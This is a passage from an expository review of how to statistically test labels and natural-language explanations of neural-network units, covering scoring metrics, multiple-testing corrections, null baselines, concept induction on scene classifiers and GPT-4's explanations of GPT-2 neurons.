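of the true error. This is the earlier margin without the term ln|C|. That term allowed for the chance that one of many labels would fit the sample by luck, and now there is only one label. It makes no difference whether that label came from an exhaustive search, a language model or a guess. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the same bound for experiments that change a network's internal values.

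The table gives the margin at δ = 0.05 and shows what happens when the test inputs also choose the label.

| Label | m = 50 | m = 200 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the test | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Best of 5 finalists on the test inputs | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Best of 20,000 words on the test inputs | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Best of all 20-token sentences on the test inputs | above 1 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

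Two hundred fresh inputs are enough to measure the error of any given label to within ten percentage points, whether the label is good or bad. Finding a good label may take far more inputs.

To see how the guarantee can fail, suppose half the test inputs activate the unit and 1,000 candidate labels are unrelated to it, so each label agrees with the unit on half of all inputs. If the labels' mistakes are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one label agrees on 36 or more of 50 test inputs. An investigator who picks that label and uses the first row of the table will report an accuracy of 72%, give or take 19 points. The true accuracy, 50%, is outside that range.

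The same thing happens less visibly when someone rewords a label after reading its mistakes on the test inputs, or moves the unit's cut-off to improve the score. The reworded label needs to be tested on a new sample.

### What each score rewards

Accuracy is the easiest score to guarantee, but it is not very informative for a unit that rarely fires. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show a crosswalk, and a unit fires on exactly those 100. The table treats the unit as either on or off and compares the right label with four wrong ones. Under each label is the number of images it applies to. The two broad labels apply to all 100 crosswalk images.

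| Score | "crosswalk" (100) | "crosswalk with people on it" (50) | "road marking" (200) | "outdoor scene" (2,000) | "unicorn" (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Precision: share of activating images that have the concept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall: share of images with the concept that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | undefined |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 |
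| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| AUROC, images with the concept against the rest | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 | 0.53 | undefined |
| AUROC, activating images against the rest | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 | undefined |

"Unicorn" has the same accuracy as "road marking". Precision is perfect for "outdoor scene", and recall is perfect for the label that misses half the crosswalks. AUROC has one of these two weaknesses, depending on which images it compares. The version Yan and colleagues studied barely penalises the narrow label. The other measures how often the label separates an activating image from another image, and it gives "outdoor scene" 0.90.

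F1, IoU and correlation penalise both kinds of mistake. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. But neither score shows which way a label is wrong. The narrow label and "road marking", for example, tie on both. Reporting precision and recall as well would show the difference.

### Two sanity checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) systematically tests 18 such scores. It first shows that evaluations from 19 studies share one form, though they look very different. Each computes a score from two lists, one of the unit's activations and one of how far the concept is present in each input. The studies differ in the score, who or what judges how far the concept is present, whether an "input" is a whole image or a single pixel or token, and the probing set.

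Their two checks start with the correct label for a unit and damage it:

- The *missing labels test* removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes the label too narrow.
- The *extra labels test* adds the concept to random inputs until about twice as many have it, which makes the label too broad.

A good score should fall both times. The researchers required a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They ran the checks on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

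| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both checks | F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC |
| Miss labels that are too broad | precision, balanced accuracy, AUROC for activating inputs against the rest, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Miss labels that are too narrow | recall, inverse balanced accuracy, AUROC for inputs with the concept against the rest, difference in mean activation |
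| Fail both checks | accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation |

The table uses "precision" and "recall" as above, but the paper swaps their meanings. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between precision and recall as the cut-off for applying the concept varies. Two other scores were inconclusive.

Precision never fell in the extra labels test, since adding the concept to more inputs can't reduce the share of activating inputs that have it. Accuracy fails because its drop can be too small to detect. If a unit fires on one input in a thousand, losing half of a perfect label's positives lowers accuracy by only 0.0005, and with 1,000 test inputs the margin of error is about 80 times larger than that.

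The result for correlation matters most in practice, because researchers studying language models often calculate correlation on a *top-and-random* sample, which combines the inputs that activate a unit most strongly with random inputs. In the extra labels test, correlation fell for 99.9% of real units on ordinary random samples, but for only 60% on samples of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Such samples contain too few of the inputs to which a broad label wrongly applies.

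Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct label is known, such as output neurons, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, and accuracy 0.72. They recommend using scores that pass both checks, and name correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC as the best. One flaw of cosine similarity is that it changes if you add a constant to all of a unit's activations.

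Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement. Recall failed one of them but scored 0.80 on the units with known labels, almost as high as IoU.

Evaluations that use generated test images usually count the ordinary photographs used for comparison as negatives, although some may show the concept. This resembles the missing labels test, so these evaluations tend to use scores that tolerate missing labels, and those scores favour narrow labels. One remedy is to measure recall on generated inputs and precision on natural ones, then combine the two into F1.

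### Thousands of units and labels

Researchers often test labels for a whole layer, rather than for one unit, and report those that pass a significance test at the 5% level. A useless label passes such a test one time in twenty. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, M tests of false claims at level α produce M × α false positives on average.

| Tests, if every label is useless | Expected false confirmations at α = 0.05 |
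|---|---|
| 64 neurons, one label each | 3 |
| 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features, one label each | about 1,600 |
| 1,000 units, 20,000 words each | 1 million |

Many confirmed labels can be wrong even when some of the labels tested are right. If 100 of 1,000 labels are right and all 100 pass, about 45 of the 900 wrong ones will pass too, so about 31% of the confirmed labels will be wrong.

A label may pass a significance test without being accurate. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports that 29 of 32 labels passed at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two passes. But the test measured only whether activations tend to be higher on images of the concept. A neuron labelled "snowy mountain" responded to 95% of snowy mountains and also to 53% of other images. A difference like that is easy to confirm with enough images,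 but the label is still a poor description of when the neuron fires.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides α by the number of tests, M. With 1,000 tests, each label must pass at the 0.00005 level, and the chance of any false confirmation stays below 5%. A less strict aim is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of confirmed claims that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one that is at most its rank times q/M, where q is the permitted rate. It confirms the claim with that p-value and all claims ranked before it.

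*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses another method, *knockoffs*, to find features related to the sentiment of film reviews. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to sentiment. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts sentiment better than its copy by a large enough margin. The required margin depends on how often copies beat the originals.

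With a target rate of 10%, it selected 129 of the 512 most active features. The paper concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but a test can miss real relationships. The 10% is also an average over repeated studies, so the error rate among these 129 could be higher. The copies are built as if activations followed a bell curve, whereas sparse-autoencoder features are mostly zero.

Testing units one at a time can miss units that duplicate each other, because each adds little to the rest. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) therefore groups similar units into a tree. It tests the whole layer first, then tests smaller groups only within groups that pass. The significance level is α for the whole layer, α divided by the number of units for a single unit, and somewhere in between for groups. If two units are nearly identical,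 the procedure can stop at the pair.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Ordinary p-values and margins of error assume that the investigator fixed the number of inputs in advance. Someone who checks the result after every hundred inputs and stops when it looks good has many chances to get a good result by luck. *Anytime-valid* tests remain correct however often the investigator checks.

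These tests work like a bet against the claim that a label is useless. Suppose again that half the inputs activate the unit, and that a useless label agrees with it at most half the time. The investigator starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 after each agreement and by 0.4 after each disagreement. If the label is useless, the capital doesn't grow on average, because (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, so if it does, the investigator can stop then and reject the claim at the 5% level. Seven agreements in a row are enough, and a label that agrees 80% of the time needs about 16 inputs.

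The capital is an *e-value*, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines as a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the claim being tested is true.

Asiaee applies the idea to margins of error. A simple version divides δ among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 inputs from 0.04 to 0.09. A version based on bets adapts to how much the scores vary and can need far fewer runs. One test on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, checked whether a circuit of 13 attention heads recovers at least 90% of a behaviour on average. Confirming that it does took 1,875 runs with the simple version and 102 with the betting version.

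*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) combines such bets with control of the false discovery rate. The test compares the model's behaviour with and without each feature. Confirming k of K features at rate α requires each of the k to have an e-value of at least K/(kα), which controls the false discovery rate even if the features are strongly related. The experiment used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". At α = 0.05, six of 89 candidate features passed, while knockoffs found none on the same data. Each of the six needed an e-value of about 297, compared with 20 if only one feature had been tested.

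Five of the six features had published interpretations that match the task. That is encouraging, but the test shows only that the model depends on the feature for this task, so a feature could pass even if its label were completely wrong.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analyses tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining networks have similar problems, since they can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

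Its proposal is to treat every explanation as an estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q).

For a label, a question is "does the unit fire on this input?", the allowed explanations are the concept language, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. L(e) is then the error from PAC learning. The paper separates four ways to fail, each of which has a counterpart in labelling:

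- *Estimation error*: the sample was too small, or the investigator tried too many labels.
- *Misspecification*: even the best label in the language is bad.
- *Non-identifiability*: several labels fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: the label fits the activations, but the claim is that the network uses the concept.

A fresh sample deals with the first problem and reveals the second. It can't settle the third if the rivals agree on nearly every input the source produces, and it doesn't help with the fourth.

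One objection is that these are faults of particular methods, and that better methods will correct them. The paper replies that many corrections so far, such as comparing with random baselines, are statistical remedies researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. It also concedes that researchers can choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, and asks them to report the choice. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* goes further and requires them to register a prediction before generating the test data.

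### Choosing what to compare a score with

A label's score means little unless we know what an unrelated label would score by chance. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of inputs and an unrelated label also applies to 90%. By chance, both occur on 81% of inputs and at least one occurs on 99%, so the IoU is 0.82. If the unit and the label each occur on 5% of inputs instead, the IoU is below 0.03. An IoU of 0.5 is therefore well above chance for the rare unit but below chance for the common one.

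A *null comparison* measures this directly. The investigator runs the same procedure on B versions of the data or network from which the supposed relationship is missing, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With B null versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 versions. Confirming one of 1,000 units at the 0.05 level with Bonferroni's correction would take at least 19,999 versions. That is practical if each version only shuffles a list, but not if each requires running a new network.

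Which null is suitable depends on the claim:

- *Shuffled data or labels.* Shuffling which inputs have the concept tests whether the label is related to the unit at all. Giving each unit another unit's label is a harder test, because it shows whether the score depends on this particular label or would be as high for any typical one.
- *A random network.* Running the whole method on a network with random weights tests whether the result depends on training. A high score there doesn't make the label false, since a random unit may really respond to a certain word. Keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything.
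- *A rule that ignores the explanation.* If the test items give away the answer, a scorer can do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes stored tests in which a rule that only checks whether the middle token carries a mark beats the language models that read the explanations.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the best score a rule that reads only the marks can get on the same items, and if that lead disappears when the explanations are shuffled. It is better still to remove the clue by giving the marks the same distribution in positive and negative items. Any rule that reads only the marks then has a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%.

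Beating a null is still only weak evidence that a label is correct. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined features from sparse autoencoders trained on small language models. It labeled each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active, and accepted the feature if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This test rejected all 16 null features, including random directions and scrambled copies. The paper then tested accepted features on separate data by removing them from the model. Of those that could be evaluated, only 45% affected predictions of their own token significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. Some of the other 55% may be labeled correctly but have no unique effect because another part of the model does the same job.

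Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that a feature's statistical score can be a poor guide to its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the top-ranked feature for the task hardly changed that probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Across four models, predictions based on a linear probe got the direction of such effects right in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions based on the model's own gradients, which measure how its output responds to small internal changes, were right in 91–97%.

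## How well logic-based labelling has worked on real networks

A research group at Kansas State University has carried out every step of concept induction on real networks, from sorting images to testing the labels on new images. Its main study produced the "cross_walk" label, and the published tables list every labelled unit, so we can count the results again ourselves.

### The scene classifier

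Dalal and colleagues used ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 photographs in which annotators have marked and named the objects. They chose ten types of scene, including bathrooms, kitchens, highways and streets, and trained several networks to tell them apart. The best one, a ResNet50V2, classified about 86% of validation images correctly. They then recorded the activations of the 64 units in its last hidden layer on 1,370 photographs. Fourteen units never activated. For each of the other 50, ECII searched about two million classes for a label.

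At this stage, all 50 labels had a coverage of at least 0.96, where coverage is the share of positive and negative examples that a label sorts correctly. But coverage is a form of accuracy, so a label that applies to no examples can still score high when positive examples are scarce.

To test the labels, the researchers searched Google Images for each one and ran the network on the results, called the label's *target images*. They counted a label as confirmed if its unit activated on at least 80% of these images. Only 20 of the 50 labels were confirmed. The label "paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but its unit didn't activate on any of its 87 target images. Eleven units activated less often on their own target images than on pictures for other labels.

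Unit 1, labelled "cross_walk", activated on 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7%) and on 28.9% of the images for other labels. It also activated on 43 of another 47 crosswalk images held back for a significance test. Its median activation was 4.13 on those 47 images and zero on images for other labels.

The new pictures from the web also helped to rule out another label for unit 1. ECII's third choice was "bushes", with a coverage of 0.993 against 0.994 for "cross_walk", a difference of at most two photographs. The gap was much wider on the web pictures, because only 48% of the bush pictures activated the unit.

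### The comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

The researchers ran the same tests on labels from two other methods. CLIP-Dissect chose its labels from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, produced labels from lists of the objects in a unit's positive images and in one negative image per scene type, naming what set the positive images apart.

| Result | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
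|---|---|---|---|
| Units listed with a label | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Units with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Units that also passed the significance test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Distinct labels that passed both tests | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| Average activation rate on target images, confirmed units | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| Average activation rate on other images, confirmed units | 56% | 54% | 49% |
| Units that activated less often on target images than on others | 11 | 31 | 4 |

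The study's text and tables differ on how many distinct labels passed both tests. The text gives 19, 5 and 12, and concludes that concept induction did best. But two of concept induction's 19 successful units share the label "skyscraper", so they count as one label. GPT-4's two failures were on units labelled "living room" and "urban street scene", but both labels passed on other units, so they still count. One of those failures may be a misprint, since the table gives a p-value of 0.164 but the printed test statistic of −2.4 corresponds to about 0.016.

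GPT-4 labelled more units successfully, while concept induction produced more distinct labels, partly because its vocabulary was finer. For example, concept induction labelled three units "shower stall and cistern", "lid and soap dispenser" and "tap and crapper", while GPT-4 called all three "bathroom". The finer labels weren't more accurate. When each of these units was tested on images for the same method's other labels, its activation rate was 5 to 10 percentage points lower with GPT-4's label. This comparison is only approximate, because those images differ between methods.

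Concept induction couldn't have produced the label "bathroom", because the photographs were linked to the class hierarchy only through the objects in them. That was a serious restriction for units in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. Of GPT-4's 27 confirmed labels, 22 are one of the ten scene types the network had learned, or a close variant.

CLIP-Dissect did oddly poorly. Of the 48 units it labelled, 31 activated less often on their target images than on other images, compared with roughly half if the labels had been assigned at random. The method scored well on ResNet-50 when *CoSy* tested it with generated images, so its setup here may be the problem.

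The researchers also trained classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of all 64 units together. Linear classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy for concept induction's concepts, 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's and 87.6% for GPT-4's. The researchers point out that the best 22 of concept induction's 69 concepts averaged 96%, but the average of any long list rises if we keep only its best third. These figures describe the layer as a whole, not the individual units. One classifier recognized pictures of paper towels and jars with 84% accuracy, although the unit with that label had activated on none of them. Other units evidently carry information about such pictures.

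All of this is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is far behind the language models of late 2026. The journal version, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same comparison and also reports an experiment in which people judged the explanations. They preferred explanations written by other people, and found GPT-4's easier to understand than ECII's.

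### What the confirmation test misses

Unit 18 shows how little a confirmed label can establish. Concept induction labelled it "slope", CLIP-Dissect "dining" and GPT-4 "outdoor scenery". All three labels were confirmed and passed the significance test. The unit activated on 92% or 93% of the target images for each label, but also on 70% to 74% of the other images.

The 80% rule allows this because it measures only recall, which doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to nearly everything, almost any label will pass. Unit 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway), activated on 85% of the pictures for other labels, so a typical unrelated label would have had a good chance of being confirmed. The significance test doesn't fix this because it doesn't require a match.

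However, some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Pictures for "skyscraper" count as other images for the label "building", although they show buildings. The unit labelled "building" activated on 72% of its other images, and many of those must show buildings.

The cut-offs also changed between the search and the test. According to the captions for the test results, a unit had to reach 80% of its maximum to count as active. But elsewhere the journal version gives the same test percentages as the share of images with any activation above zero. By that second measure, a web picture with an activation at 10% of the maximum would support the label in the test, although the search counted anything up to 20% as negative.

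This mismatch makes the test easier to pass, but it also makes the units look less selective than they are. Unit 1 activated on 28% of pictures without a crosswalk when any activation counted, but on only 7% when the activation had to exceed a fifth of the maximum.

### Error margins for the labels

That 7% comes from a follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, which examines the neglected non-target images. For each label, the researchers measured the percentage of web pictures without the concept that still activated the unit, at four cut-offs. They call this percentage the label's *error margin*.

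They then checked the margins on 1,050 ADE20K photographs. The existing annotations were too incomplete for this, so they paid people to mark which of 33 concepts each photograph showed. For four of the labels, the table shows what share of the images without the concept activated the unit.

| Label | Images | Any activation | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
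| cross_walk | web | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| | ADE20K | 21.5% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| buffet | web | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| | ADE20K | 40.1% | 25.8% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| central reservation | web | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| | ADE20K | 44.9% | 34.3% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| building and dome | web | 78.2% | 45.1% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| | ADE20K | 26.2% | 5.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

If the margins carried over to ADE20K, the ADE20K figures would be no higher than the web figures. This holds for "building and dome" at every cut-off and for "buffet" at none. For "cross_walk", the ADE20K figure is higher at every cut-off above zero, and at 40% of the maximum it is more than six times the web figure. A likely reason is that ADE20K has many street scenes that resemble crosswalk scenes, while the web pictures for other labels include many soap dishes and saucepans, which are easy to tell apart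 from a crosswalk.

The researchers tested 33 labels at four cut-offs and found a significantly lower rate on ADE20K in 72 of the 132 tests. Chance alone would produce about seven, which means many of the differences are not due to chance. But one of the 72 is "central reservation" at the 60% cut-off, where the table shows a higher rate on ADE20K. The paper also reports a p-value below one in a million for an overall decrease, but that test included only the labels that had already passed, which made a decrease almost certain to appear.

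The paper also misinterprets its error margin. It says that when the "buffet" unit's activation exceeds 20% of its maximum, the network has detected a buffet, and that at most about 12% of these detections are wrong. But the 12% is the share of images without a buffet that activate the unit, not the share of detections that are wrong. Suppose 1% of images show a buffet and the unit activates on all of them. In 10,000 images, it would activate on 100 with a buffet and about 1,225 without one, so about 92% of the detections would be wrong.

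The researchers also measured these rates for groups of units, and the results were more encouraging. One of the units labelled "skyscraper" activated on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of other pictures. If we count a skyscraper only when that unit and three related ones all activate, the rates are 81% and 13%. If each of the four must also exceed 20% of its maximum activation, the rate on other pictures falls below 1%. The paper doesn't report how many skyscraper pictures pass this stricter test, so we can't tell how much recall falls.

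### A repeat on other scenes

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, on ten scene types from SUN2012, another annotated collection of scenes. The test confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 units, compared with 20 units for the first network. The 32 units had 24 distinct labels.

The test was weak here too, because confirmed units activated on an average of 53% of the pictures for other labels, close to the 56% in the first study. The rates ranged from 23% for "crosswalk" to 78% for "fence". Six units received the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the scene types the network had learned, and we can't tell from the label how the six differ.

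Both networks had a fairly selective crosswalk unit, which is encouraging because their designs and training photographs differed. Both had learned to recognize streets, where crosswalks are a useful clue. The repeat didn't include any other labelling method, so it doesn't help compare this one with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4.

### Texture and edges in farm photographs

Object names suit units near the output of a scene classifier as labels, but units in earlier layers often respond to simpler properties such as edges and textures. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) therefore uses image measurements as the vocabulary for concept induction.

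The study, dated November 2026, followed a worrying finding that image classifiers trained on farm and plant photographs could often predict the right class from a 20-pixel-wide patch of mostly background. In one collection with two classes, they averaged 91% accuracy on such patches. The researchers wanted to know which properties of the patches the units responded to.

The experiments covered five collections, five patch positions, four network designs and layers at three depths, with 50 units selected from each layer. A program described each patch with 338 measurements, grouped into families such as edges, shapes and several kinds of texture. It divided each measurement's range into intervals, and an ontology recorded which interval each patch fell into. DL-Learner then searched for a label for each unit, using one family of measurements at a time. A label might be that a certain texture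 measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150.

The search used 70% of the patches, and the researchers tested the labels on the other 30%. They counted a unit-feature pair (a unit together with a family of measurements) as validated if it met both of these conditions:

- Activations were significantly higher on patches that fitted the label than on the rest, at the 5% level.
- The difference was large enough, with a *Cliff's delta* of at least 0.33. This is the chance that a random patch with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random patch without it, minus the chance that it activates the unit less strongly.

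A Cliff's delta of 0.33 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Requiring that value is stricter than using a significance test alone, but still far from requiring a match. AUROC in this form also barely penalizes labels that are too narrow.

Of 105,000 unit-feature pairs, 48,013 were tested and 13,164 of those (27.4%) passed. Many of the untested pairs were excluded because DL-Learner found no label or returned one too general to test. For one family of shape measurements, every label it returned was "Thing", which is true of everything.

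The study doesn't report how many pairs would pass by chance, but we can work out an upper limit. If every label were useless, we would expect no more than about 2,400 of the 48,013 pairs to pass at the 5% level, so most of the 13,164 that passed probably reflect real associations. This limit can't show whether training produced those associations, because an untrained network also responds to edges and textures, and the researchers didn't run the procedure on one.

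The share of validated pairs fell with depth, from an average of 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in later ones and 12.0% in the deepest. The researchers conclude that the network represents these visual properties most clearly at middle depth. But they had asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families were worth testing at which layer, so they didn't run the same tests on every layer. Edges and Gabor filters (a measure of directional texture) had the highest success rates, 64.5% and 60.9%, and the researchers tested them only at middle depth.

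Families that they tested at all three depths give a fairer comparison:

| Family of measurements | Middle | Later | Deepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamura (texture as people perceive it) | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial patterns) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Four moments (spread and shape of the brightness distribution) | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.4% |

The decline is therefore real for these families, but for Tamura textures it is much smaller than the overall figures suggest. The decline also doesn't mean that deep units are harder to explain, because a deep unit that responds to leaves may have no accurate label in a vocabulary of textures, just as a unit that responds to bathrooms had none in a vocabulary of objects.

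Heavier reliance on the background was not associated with more validated pairs. The success rate was 29% for the collection in which the networks reached 91% accuracy on patches, and about the same for a flower collection in which they did barely better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that an association between a property and a unit doesn't show that the network uses the property to classify the image.

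### What logic adds and what it costs

A logical label has a fixed meaning. Given an image's annotations, a program can prove whether "road and car" applies, and anyone can check each step of the proof. The program can also work out how labels are related. For example, one unit's label, "edifice and skyscraper", is a narrower version of another's, "skyscraper", because every image that fits the first also fits the second. GPT-4's labels for the same network include "street scene", "urban street scene", "outdoor urban scene" and "cityscape", and their wording doesn't determine whether these are four concepts or one.

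The web-search test loses much of this advantage. The researchers type "footboard, chain" into Google Images and treat the results as examples of the label, but no program checks that the pictures show both objects. The agricultural study avoids this problem by using measurements to decide whether each held-out patch fits the label. The scene studies could do the same with annotated photographs that ECII hasn't seen, if the annotations were complete enough.

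Good annotations are expensive, though. For the error-margin study, the researchers paid five people $5 each per batch of 30 photographs to fill in missing annotations, a total of $875 for 1,050 photographs and 33 concepts. The collection was already among the most thoroughly annotated. Somebody also has to choose or build an ontology for the subject, which Dalal and colleagues describe as the one step they can't automate. They recommend this effort for specialized fields and consider CLIP-Dissect or a language model adequate when time is short.

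Computed measurements remove the need for annotation, but they make the labels harder to understand. The label "a Gabor value between 0.105 and 0.150" is exact, yet few people could picture the images it describes.

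## How reliable explanations written by language models are

A language model can describe a unit in ordinary English without annotated inputs or an ontology. Such explanations are cheap to produce and easy to read, and they are now the usual way to label sparse-autoencoder features, which are too numerous for people to describe by hand. But the model typically sees a few dozen excerpts at most, far fewer than the theory requires to guarantee an explanation in free prose. Whether an explanation deserves trust therefore depends on how well it is tested afterwards, usually by another language model.

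### Explaining and scoring

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A program collects excerpts that activate the unit and records how strongly each token activates it.
2. A language model, the *explainer*, reads the excerpts and writes a phrase or sentence, such as "words for roads".
3. A language model, the *scorer*, reads the explanation and uses it to make predictions about a set of test excerpts. The score measures how well these predictions match the unit's real activations.

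Three versions of the last step are common.

| Test | What the scorer sees besides the explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | a text | the activation on every token |
| Detection | an excerpt | whether any token in it activates the unit |
| Fuzzing | an excerpt with some tokens marked | whether the marked tokens are what the explanation describes |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Detection and fuzzing often use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the scorer's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative ones, so random guessing gets 0.5.

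Testing an explanation on a new sample of excerpts can confirm that it is good, however few excerpts the explainer saw, but the sample must not include those excerpts. Chen found that the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's software for this procedure, uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's excerpts and the test excerpts, so the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test excerpts for every feature.

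### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons and then simulated their activations from the explanations. According to OpenAI's summary, explanations for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In a sample of 400 neurons, Chen found an average correlation of 0.16.

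In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether the explanations with high scores were accurate. They took 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and, for each one, collected some test sentences with words that fit the explanation and others with words that activated the neuron.

On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their explanations, and the explanations fit 50% of the words that activated the neurons. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage in earlier sections. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. A neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

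Part of the gap comes from Huang and colleagues counting any activation above zero, while the original score depended heavily on each neuron's strongest activations. The rest comes from a lack of suitable negative examples in the original test, which used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the error shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001".

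OpenAI found that more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average. But even a perfect explainer can't distinguish a neuron that responds to "2000" from one that responds to both "2000" and "2001" if "2001" never appears in the text it is given. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's responses to them. This approach was later developed in agents such as SAGE.

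Vague wording made some explanations hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to". One explanation was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which left it unclear whether pasta counted.

### Whether the explained neurons affect the output

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons as the explanations suggest. For example, if some neurons were described as representing years, the researchers would run the network on "The year after 2000 is" and record those neurons' activations. They would then run it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. If the neurons do represent the year, the network should output "2001" instead of "2024".

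The researchers tested explanations about numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they swapped the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations that matched it. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as swapping the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Only the explanations about numbers did better.

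Choosing neurons directly by how well their activations matched the concept worked much better on every task than choosing them by their explanations. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The explanations had therefore failed to pick out neurons that were more relevant. Single neurons are also a poor unit for this test, since swapping just one did not change the answer in the expected way on any task tested.

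### Explanations of random networks

Later work has mostly explained sparse-autoencoder features, which are supposed to represent single concepts more often than neurons do. Explanations of these features often score well, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a high score needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the score for a random transformer.

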